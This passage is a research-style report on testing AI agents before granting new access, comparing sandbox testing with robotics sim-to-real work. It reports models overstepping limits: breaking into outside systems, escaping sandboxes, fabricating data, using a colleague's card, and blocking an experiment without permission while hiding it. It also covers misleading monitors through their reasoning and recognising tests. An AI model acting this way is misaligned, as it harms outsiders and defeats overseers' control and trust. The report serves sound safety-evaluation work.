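Developers can also train restraint directly. Anthropic builds what it calls alignment environments, some by altering ordinary tasks. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the agent earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic measured the effect on Mythos 5 by comparing two versions that branched from the same point midway through training: the released model and one trained on a broader set of alignment environments. Each version went through 12 simulated scenarios five times, and another model graded how biased its reasoning was, from 1 (best) to 10.

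| Version of Mythos 5 | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 6 | about 5.2 |
| Released model | 4 | about 4.1 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2 | about 2.8 |

The scenarios were not part of training, so some of this restraint carried over to new situations. The released model also improved on the starting point, but by about half as much. Its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may account for some of the difference. Each score is based on only 60 simulated runs.

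Anthropic had early versions of a few alignment environments ready when it trained Mythos 5. It doubted their quality, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy and little evidence that they would help. It trained one version of the model with the environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now calls leaving out the environments a mistake.

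That decision shows how hard it is to value restraint before an accident. Employees could notice within days that a model gave up too easily, but existing tests revealed little about what it would do in a cyber exercise with an open internet connection.

### What models learn from simulated worlds

Most training environments are simulations, so a model that decides its surroundings are fake is usually right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were fake. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other people's accounts. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox.

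Within the affected families of tasks, the rate of this excuse fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. The late-training rate was 0.02% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.21% for Opus 5, yet Opus 5 later had one of the lowest scores for biased reasoning. How often a model uses this excuse in training is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in other tests.

Anthropic suggests that such training may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. For this assumption to cause bad behaviour, the model must also conclude that it may do anything in a simulation. Developers can discourage that conclusion, even when the model really is in a simulation, by penalising destructive shortcuts there. An agent trained this way would not need to work out whether its surroundings were real to behave well.

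### What the explanations predict for an untried tool

An agent could fail to show restraint because its refusal training was narrow, because its training rewarded persistence, or because it was trained in simulated worlds. These explanations lead to different expectations about how an agent will behave when it first receives a production credential.

| Explanation | When misuse is most likely | Most useful evidence before granting access |
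|---|---|---|
| Narrow refusal training | Someone asks for a harmful action that the credential makes possible | Refusals of similar requests with tools available |
| Rewarded persistence | The agent cannot finish a legitimate task in the permitted way | Behavior on impossible tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut |
| Simulated training worlds | The agent is unsure whether the system is real | Destructive actions in training that the agent excused as simulated |

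A habit of persistence fits the 2026 incidents best, since agents often overstepped when they were stuck, both in OpenAI's training runs and in the later tests. Narrow refusal training explains little about these incidents, because nobody had asked the agents to take the actions that caused the damage.

The belief in a simulation was probably more of an excuse than a cause. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognized as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, and it never mentioned a simulation in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 did call its surroundings a simulation, but when Anthropic edited the transcript to make this less plausible, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

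Mythos 5 made many other excuses during training. Of the episodes Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 42% involved the argument that the tests would not check something, and only 0.5% involved the argument that the situation was not real. Removing one excuse may therefore just lead a persistent model to use another. An assessor will usually learn more from how an agent behaves when it is stuck than from what it says it believes about its surroundings.

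### The case for training broad values

If a model learns to refuse particular kinds of request, each new tool may allow harms that those refusals don't cover. The main argument for training broad values instead is that a model that has learned, for example, to avoid damaging other people's property doesn't need separate training for each tool.

*SIGMA* (2026) trained models on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, guided by a written specification of how a model should behave. The models then behaved better in multi-step agent tests, although they had not practised any agent tasks. They still rarely refused harmless requests, and their general abilities remained stable. The content of the training mattered. One of the two reward signals, used alone, reduced harmful compliance in AgentHarm but did not help in tests of whether agents act against their users.

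Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Biased reasoning declined across its recent models before the company began tracking it closely, so at least some of the improvement came from training aimed at something else. Lynch and colleagues also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on earlier simulations in which its models blackmailed people.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no such training can be enough, because an action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, and that authority does not appear in the text the model sees. The paper concludes that safety must come from limited permissions enforced outside the model. The argument is persuasive when two identical commands differ only in whether someone approved them. But users can often state the limits, and an agent can ask about them. Many of OpenAI's agents knew their task did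 not cover Hugging Face and attacked it anyway. More information about their authority probably would not have helped them, but better values could have.

Broad values can also lead an agent to exceed its authority. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI laboratory running an experiment that a model might consider harmful to AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, though both told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. The scenario was designed to provoke such behavior, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models. Still, an agent could use a new credential for a purpose that it considers good but nobody has approved. Values training therefore has to teach an agent to respect the limits of a task, even when it disagrees with whoever set them.

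## What robotics has learned from simulators that differ from reality

Roboticists often train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot that can break things. Like the company with the coding agent, they have to decide how far to trust what they saw in training. Some have measured how well simulated results predict real ones.

### The reality gap and its sources

The reality gap is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and in the physical world. For a policy π, it is

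|J<sub>sim</sub>(π) − J<sub>real</sub>(π)|

where J is the policy's average score. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and 40% of real ones has a gap of 50 percentage points. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. They point out that a policy can perform well on a real robot even if its simulator was inaccurate, provided the policy is robust to the differences.

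The differences have many sources:

- Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform, and friction changes with speed. Simulators often save computing time by treating contact as happening at single points, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality.
- Real depth cameras leave gaps at the edges of objects, but many simulators only add simple random noise to an ideal image.
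- Most simulators assume that motors respond instantly. Real motors lag, and messages to them can arrive late or get lost.
- Simulated rooms lack much of the clutter of real ones. They may also lack the virtual walls that engineers use to keep a real robot in its work area.
- Simulated people usually follow set patterns of movement and react in basic ways.

According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, careful modelling can often correct a simulator's errors in joint limits and calibration, but delay, friction and deformation are harder to simulate accurately.

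### Missing events and impossible shortcuts

A simulator can leave out something that happens in reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's robot policies in a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. They edited hazards into the scenes. Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block, a problem that a scene without a hand could not have revealed. In another scene, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behavior.

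Learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict a robot's next state, can fail to model events that are missing from their training data. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained such simulators on a published recording of a four-legged robot walking for 200 seconds without falling. Every simulator trained from scratch on this recording produced policies that fell or stood still in a separate physics model, which was used in place of a real robot. The lack of falls may not be the main cause, because the recording was also very short.

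A simulator can also allow something that is impossible in reality. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, a policy with direct control of the motor commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The study suggests that policies will exploit whatever their simulator cannot penalise, but says its experiments don't prove this. Learned simulators have a similar weakness. *WoVR* (2026) explains that errors can build up until the simulator shows a success that would not have happened in reality, and training then rewards the policy for reaching it.

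If a simulator leaves out an event that happens in reality, the policy gets no practice with it. But if the simulator allows a shortcut that is impossible in reality and raises the score, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards it, so longer training can widen the reality gap.

Software sandboxes have both problems. They can leave out events that occur at deployment, such as gaining access to a production credential, and they can allow shortcuts that are impossible in real work, such as exploiting a flaw to copy the answer.

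### What the usual remedies can fix

**Domain randomisation** trains one policy in many slightly different simulated worlds. The developer chooses properties whose real values are uncertain, such as an object's mass, the friction of a surface or the delay in a motor, and sets a range for each. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for different episodes, so the policy has to work across the ranges to earn a high average reward. If the real values fall within the ranges, the real world is like another of the simulated variations. The drawback is that the policy becomes cautious. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation can make a policy more robust but ultimately limits its performance.

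Randomisation changes the values of a simulator's parameters but not the kinds of things it can simulate. If every simulated object is rigid, varying mass and friction will never produce a soft one, such as a sponge. A policy trained this way might still handle a sponge well, but its scores in simulation are no evidence that it will.

**System identification** uses real measurements to set the simulator's parameters. The developer records how the real robot moves in response to commands, replays those commands in the simulator, and adjusts the parameters until the simulated movement matches the real one as closely as possible. The policy then trains in the adjusted simulator.

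For example, if a block sliding at 1 metre per second stops after 17 centimetres, the friction coefficient is about 1² / (2 × 9.8 × 0.17) = 0.30. But suppose the block stopped because it hit a small ridge that the simulator lacks. The calculation would still give 0.30, and the simulator would then predict too much friction everywhere else on the table.

Aljalbout and colleagues warn that system identification may fail when a simulator's basic assumptions are wrong. Developers can instead train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements and use it to correct the simulator. The network can capture an effect the simulator's equations leave out, but only if the effect occurred in the recorded movements. The corrections may also not work in another simulator, since *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) notes that values fitted for one simulator may not suit another.

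**Fine-tuning on real data** continues training a simulation-trained policy with examples from the real robot. *ReDex* (2026) does this for robot hands. It keeps the original policy fixed, collects physical corrections to individual fingers that show how the hand should have moved, and trains a new policy on those corrections and the forces involved.

Of the three methods, only fine-tuning gives the policy direct experience of a contact that the simulator never modelled, and only if the real data includes that contact. Collecting such data requires letting the robot make the contact, under supervision or at low force, which is reasonable for a finger pressing on a sponge but not for an arm striking a person.

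A developer can also restrict what the policy can do, much as one would narrow an agent's permissions, so that the simulator's faults matter less. The policy that controlled the real fish could adjust only a few settings for its swimming motion, so the simulator had to be accurate only for the motions those settings could produce.

Making a simulator more accurate does not guarantee better policies. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published walking simulator on data from the separate physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked.

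### Measuring whether simulated scores predict real ones

A more direct test is to run several policies in both the simulator and reality and compare their scores. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) did this for robots that navigate indoors.

Researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. Nine navigation models then attempted five routes in each layout, three times each, both on a real robot and in simulation. The 405 runs on the real robot took 40.5 hours, and the models did another 405 in simulation. The researchers compared the two sets of scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

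With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

Much of the problem arose because agents in the simulator slid along walls when they hit them, instead of stopping. The agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts, some of which appeared to pass through walls. On the real robot, bump sensors forced a stop on contact.

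Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and retested the same nine models. The correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The models had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from changing the test. The new figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried 22 combinations of settings and chose the best one using the same nine models.

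A single exploit can badly distort a comparison between policies. Suppose a developer tests five policies, and policy A has learned to exploit a fault in the simulator.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 50% |
| D | 60% | 45% |
| E | 50% | 30% |

The averages are 70% and 45%. For each policy, we multiply its distance from the simulated average by its distance from the real average, and these products add up to 350. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for the simulated scores and 500 for the real ones. The correlation is therefore

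350 / √(1,000 × 500) ≈ 0.50

Without policy A, the same calculation gives 475 / √(500 × 468.75) ≈ 0.98. A developer who chose the policy with the highest simulated score would deploy A, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than B's.

To justify dropping A, the developer needs evidence of the exploit beyond the weakened correlation, such as a recording of A sliding along a wall. The developer can then repair the simulator and test all five policies again.

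The remaining four policies still do much worse in reality, averaging 46% against 65% in simulation. A high correlation means that the simulator gets the order and spacing of the policies roughly right, but its scores can still be too high or too low. Four policies are also too few to pin down the 0.98 correlation. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to nearly 1, and the interval for the 0.50 runs from about −0.68 to 0.96.

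### Results for general-purpose robot policies

Researchers have since made similar comparisons for general-purpose policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many different tasks.

Four of the studies used physics simulators. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of real scenes into simulated copies, and *DREAM* (2026) also reconstructed real tasks in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran the same five policies in three existing simulators and on a real robot. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with those of RoboArena, a project that tests policies on real robots at several institutions. Two other studies, *RoboWorld* (2026) and *PlayWorld* (2026), used learned simulators.

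| Study | Real-world evidence | Correlation with simulated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, Zhang and colleagues | 6 scenes, 20 trials per policy in each | 0.90 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies, 1,115 trials | 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79 for the three simulators |
| *MolmoSpaces* | 752 trials of picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *DREAM* | 3 types of policy, 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
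| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies, RoboArena scores | 0.99 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 trials per policy | 0.88 |

The best simulators can evidently rank general-purpose policies well on the tasks these studies covered. The figures don't show which simulator is best, because the policies and tasks differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that distinguishing two correlations takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials.

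Individual success rates are uncertain too. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with 10 trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction. With 100 trials, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points.

A simulator that correlates well with reality on average can still fail under particular conditions. In *A Practical Recipe*, the simulator VLA-Arena had a correlation of 0.99 with reality when the researchers reworded the instructions, but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. Moving the objects around caused the largest drop in the policies' success in VLA-Arena, but on the real robot unfamiliar objects did, so a developer who relied on the simulator might have worked on the wrong problem. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how well seven learned simulators reproduce the ways policies fail and found substantial gaps.

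Simulators can also underestimate how often a policy succeeds. In *DREAM*, simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points below real ones in all but one case. Choromanski and colleagues ranked eight versions of Google DeepMind's policy accurately, but their simulator underestimated the policies' success rates.

Some benchmarks are too easy to separate good policies from poor ones. Jain, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the policies they tested scored 90% to 95% on Libero, an older simulated benchmark, although some performed well on a real robot and others performed poorly. The 2019 navigation contest had the same problem.

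Predicting what one policy will do in a particular case is harder than ranking several policies by their average performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) paired real and simulated trials with the same objects. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated results across objects was 0.72. For another, it was 0.59 with all four starting positions included, but about −0.05 without the hardest one. The policy usually succeeded from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

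Their method uses the paired trials to correct the simulator's average:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

If a policy averages 70% over thousands of simulated trials, and real scores are 12 points lower than simulated ones in the paired trials, the estimate of its real score is 58%. This method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25% in the two cases with higher correlations. It did not reduce the number in the third case, because the differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did.

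Most of these results are less informative for anyone who trains a policy in a simulator, because they come from general-purpose policies. Those policies learn mainly from recordings of real robots, so they have had little chance to discover a particular simulator's faults. Kadian and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had trained for 500 million steps in the simulator used to score them, and some had learned to slide. A correlation of 0.99 for policies trained elsewhere does not show whether a policy would exploit the simulator if it trained there, so *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, recommends testing for that.

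### What carries over to software agents

A developer can check a sandbox the way roboticists check a simulator, by comparing how several versions of an agent behave in the sandbox and in limited real use. If every version passes the sandbox test, the test can't rank them.

The remedies also have the same limits. Varying the repositories, tool names and network delays in a sandbox is a form of domain randomisation, but it gives an agent no practice with a production credential unless some sandboxes contain a realistic equivalent. Matching a simulated service to the real service's logs is a form of system identification, and it misses anything that isn't in the logs. A language model simulating a tool can also report a success that the real tool would not have produced.

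Robots rarely recognise a test, but a simulator's flaws can cause errors in their perception. Jain, Zhang and colleagues found that small visual differences, such as missing shadows, were the main reason that policies behaved differently in their simulator, and that a small amount of training on simulated images greatly reduced the problem. A language model might notice similar flaws and conclude that its actions have no real effects, as Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software. A more realistic sandbox may make this less likely, but the developer can't assume that a model's sandbox score reflects what it would do if it believed the consequences were real.

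Physical robot trials are also easier to repeat than trials of agents on live systems. Kadian and colleagues' robot attempted each route three times and kept no knowledge from one run to the next. Repeated trials can still end differently, as Badithela and colleagues note, but researchers can put the object back and average the results. When an agent deletes a live database or emails a customer, nobody can fully restore the starting conditions. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had created.

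Robot studies mostly measure how often policies succeed at tasks they sometimes fail, so a few dozen trials can reveal large differences between policies, though not small ones. Serious misuse of a credential may be much rarer than these failures. If an agent causes harm in one task in 2,000, there is only about a 5% chance that 100 real tasks will include at least one case. Several versions of the agent could all show zero cases, and the developer could not calculate a correlation without variation between them. The developer would have to compare more common warning signs, such as how often each version searches unrelated files for passwords.

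## Testing a system with the new access before release

Before granting new access, a developer can let the agent use a stand-in, such as a fake database or a copy of the real one. More realistic stand-ins reveal more, but they usually cost more and can allow more damage when something goes wrong.

### Four kinds of test environment

| Environment | What it can reveal | Main risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
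| Mock tools, which return prepared replies | Whether the agent calls the new tool, and with what request | Missing everything that would happen after the call | Writing the replies and keeping them up to date |
| Tools simulated by another model | How the agent behaves over many steps | Invented replies that mislead the agent or look fake | Computing time and records of real tool use |
| A copied environment | What the agent's commands actually do | Passwords or network routes in the copy that reach real systems | Building the copy and keeping it current |
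| Live access with limits | How the agent treats real people and systems | Harm to those people and systems | Constant supervision and any repairs |

Companies already use mock tools to test customer-service agents. *PRISM* (2026) describes a tester that replays a scripted conversation on the Yellow.ai platform and answers each tool call with a stored reply. This checks whether the agent's instructions lead it to make the right call, but not whether the tool works. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated conversations at the digital bank Nubank took less than ten minutes. They exposed failed tool calls, but not delays, lasting changes to data or side effects.

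Suppose a coding agent sends a command to delete records from a mock database and then checks whether they are gone. If the mock database returns stored replies, it may still list the records. A language model that simulates the database can base its reply on the earlier command and leave them out.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how convincing such simulations are. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw the real continuation of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it was fooled only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could also use:

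- the tool results from the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services.

The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a stronger model might detect differences that this judge missed. The network access also brings back some risk, because even a request to read a web page can carry private data in its URL.

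A copied environment runs the real software on copied data. It can show, for example, that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's invoices, an effect that a model simulating the software might leave out. But one agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on outside systems, and Williams and colleagues warn that reconstructing those systems exactly may be infeasible.

Live access can reveal behavior that nobody thought to simulate, but it can also put strangers at risk, as AISI's July 2026 test did. AISI says the test was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

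Less serious behavior can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

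A company can limit a live test to willing participants. For example, it could give the agent an email account that can send messages only to staff who have agreed to take part.

### Preparing and watching a test

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices that it also follows. AISI announced similar changes. Both were responding to cybersecurity tests, but most of the steps would suit any test of an agent.

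Before every evaluation, testers verify that the sandbox is isolated. By default it has no internet access and connects only to the model's own interface, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses, first by analysing the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it escapes. People supervise this test closely and run it offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. AISI used to grant internet access routinely in its cyber tests, but now requires a justification each time and is building finer controls over what agents can reach.

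Testers also confirm that the agent can complete the task in the intended way, since an agent whose target is offline will often look for another route. It also helps to give the agent a way to quit. Anthropic replayed the incident in which its research model lost contact with its target, but added a command that let the model end a broken task without penalty. When the replay started at the point where the target disappeared, the model always quit within four turns. When it started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

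Impossible tasks are useful in testing because agents tend to overstep their authority when they are stuck. A developer can give such tasks to an agent whose tools are all simulated, and use only solvable tasks when the agent might reach real systems.

Each prompt should also state the scope, including the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic advises wording these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, but the claim would then be false and could lead the model to think that real websites are fake.

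Stating the scope only at the start of a long task may not be enough to keep a model within it. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's transcript shortly before its harmful actions, then replayed the run from there. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. The replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so the model might respond better in a fresh run. Even so, a harness can easily repeat the scope at intervals.

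Finally, a monitor that has been given the scope should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's internal monitor blocks an out-of-scope action before it takes effect. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

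The model's own reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. In the research model's case, though, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Testers can cover both cases by running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

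### Anthropic's replications of the incidents

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios to find out how its other models would have behaved. In each, a language model acting as an automated auditor created the situation and tried to draw out misbehavior.

In a capture-the-flag test, the only solution was outside the stated scope, on a realistic but simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

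**Sandbox escape.** The model had an ordinary task in software engineering, data and machine learning, or system administration. It could not finish the task without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary.

In the Hugging Face scenario, Anthropic gave the model a cybersecurity task that it could not complete honestly and told it in the prompt that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. To get the flag, the model had to take over a simulated package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face and use a stolen token to read private data. It could also find a message board with instructions from other agents. Anthropic kept the exploits simple so that the scenario would test the model's willingness to use them rather than its skill.

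The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved. The capture-the-flag figures are based on 150 runs.

| Model | Severe harm in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
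| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The sandbox results improved more steadily from one generation to the next. In Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.6 was more likely than Mythos 5 to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do so.

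The Hugging Face result is more informative because the variant trained to reward hack scored 38%. If every model had scored 0%, the scenario might have been one that no model would fail. The variant's score shows that the scenario can detect a model willing to attack.

Mythos 5 scored 82% in one scenario and 0% in another, so a score from a single scenario is a poor summary of a model's propensities. Anthropic also warns that the auditor's pressure probably raised the rates, and says it doesn't know how often deployed models encounter such conditions.

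### When the model is right that nothing is real

Whenever a model did severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario, it seemed to believe the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described those it dealt with as bots or actors.

Mythos 5 was wrong to think it was in a simulation during the real incident but right during the replication, which makes the replication's result hard to interpret. One model might act freely in a simulation but stop if it thought real people could be hurt. Another might call anything a simulation if that let it finish the task. Both would attack in the test and give the same explanation. Outside the test, the first would be dangerous only if it mistook something real for a simulation, while the second would be dangerous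 whenever it was stuck on a task.

Testers can separate the two by changing the evidence and checking whether the behavior changes. Anthropic did this by editing the transcript of a real incident involving Mythos 5. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing malicious software, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, regardless of the signs. When a line of output explicitly said that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by that route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

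Opus 4.7 already believed its target was a real company, and it acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. A record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. For a model like this, a tester would learn more by varying the signs of permission than by making the simulation more realistic.

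Developers can also replay an incident with a different model, but one transcript is not enough because the result can vary between transcripts. Anthropic had Opus 5 take the next turn at a decisive moment in each of three incidents. Opus 5 held back every time in Mythos 5's transcript but almost never in the research model's.

### Test recognition

Models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three commercial developers scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, since a model may notice less when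 nobody asks.

Williams and colleagues found an even clearer separation with GPT-5.2. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests as tests, mainly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also misclassified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. A model that made the same judgments unprompted, and was willing to misbehave in tests, would be willing to misbehave in about one in 19 real conversations.

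A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use.

Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a study that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

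Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better or worse. The models in *Value Leakage* gave less biased answers when they knew about the test, while Anthropic's models did severe harm only when they believed the situation was fake. Testers therefore can't correct for this effect by assuming that models will always behave worse in deployment.

Some evaluators have withheld results when a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic chose not to report Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from one set of extreme scenarios because the model had often remarked that they were tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's 2025 documentation on this decision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a more recent case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment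 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Predicting behavior by replaying real use

Williams and colleagues avoided most of the usual signs of a test by starting from real conversations. They cut off each ChatGPT conversation after a user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations to see how accurately the test had predicted the model's behavior.

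The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. Its results were mixed:

- **Direction of change.** When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, including those the older test did not cover, the replays were right 84% of the time.
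- **Size of the rate.** Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That sounds better than it is, because some kinds of misbehavior are consistently far more common than others.
- **Comparison with a simple guess.** For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

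The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

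They also replayed Codex sessions with simulated tools. When GPT-5.4 replayed sessions from its own deployment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real sessions.

Outside testers who lack access to a developer's records can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data.

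The method is weakest when a system gains new access, because the old conversations come from a system that lacked it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method is accurate after a step change in affordances. A company could replay old tasks with a simulated database credential added. That would show whether the agent uses the credential without being asked, but not how it handles the new requests people will make once they know about the access.

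Even a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

### The effect of the production harness

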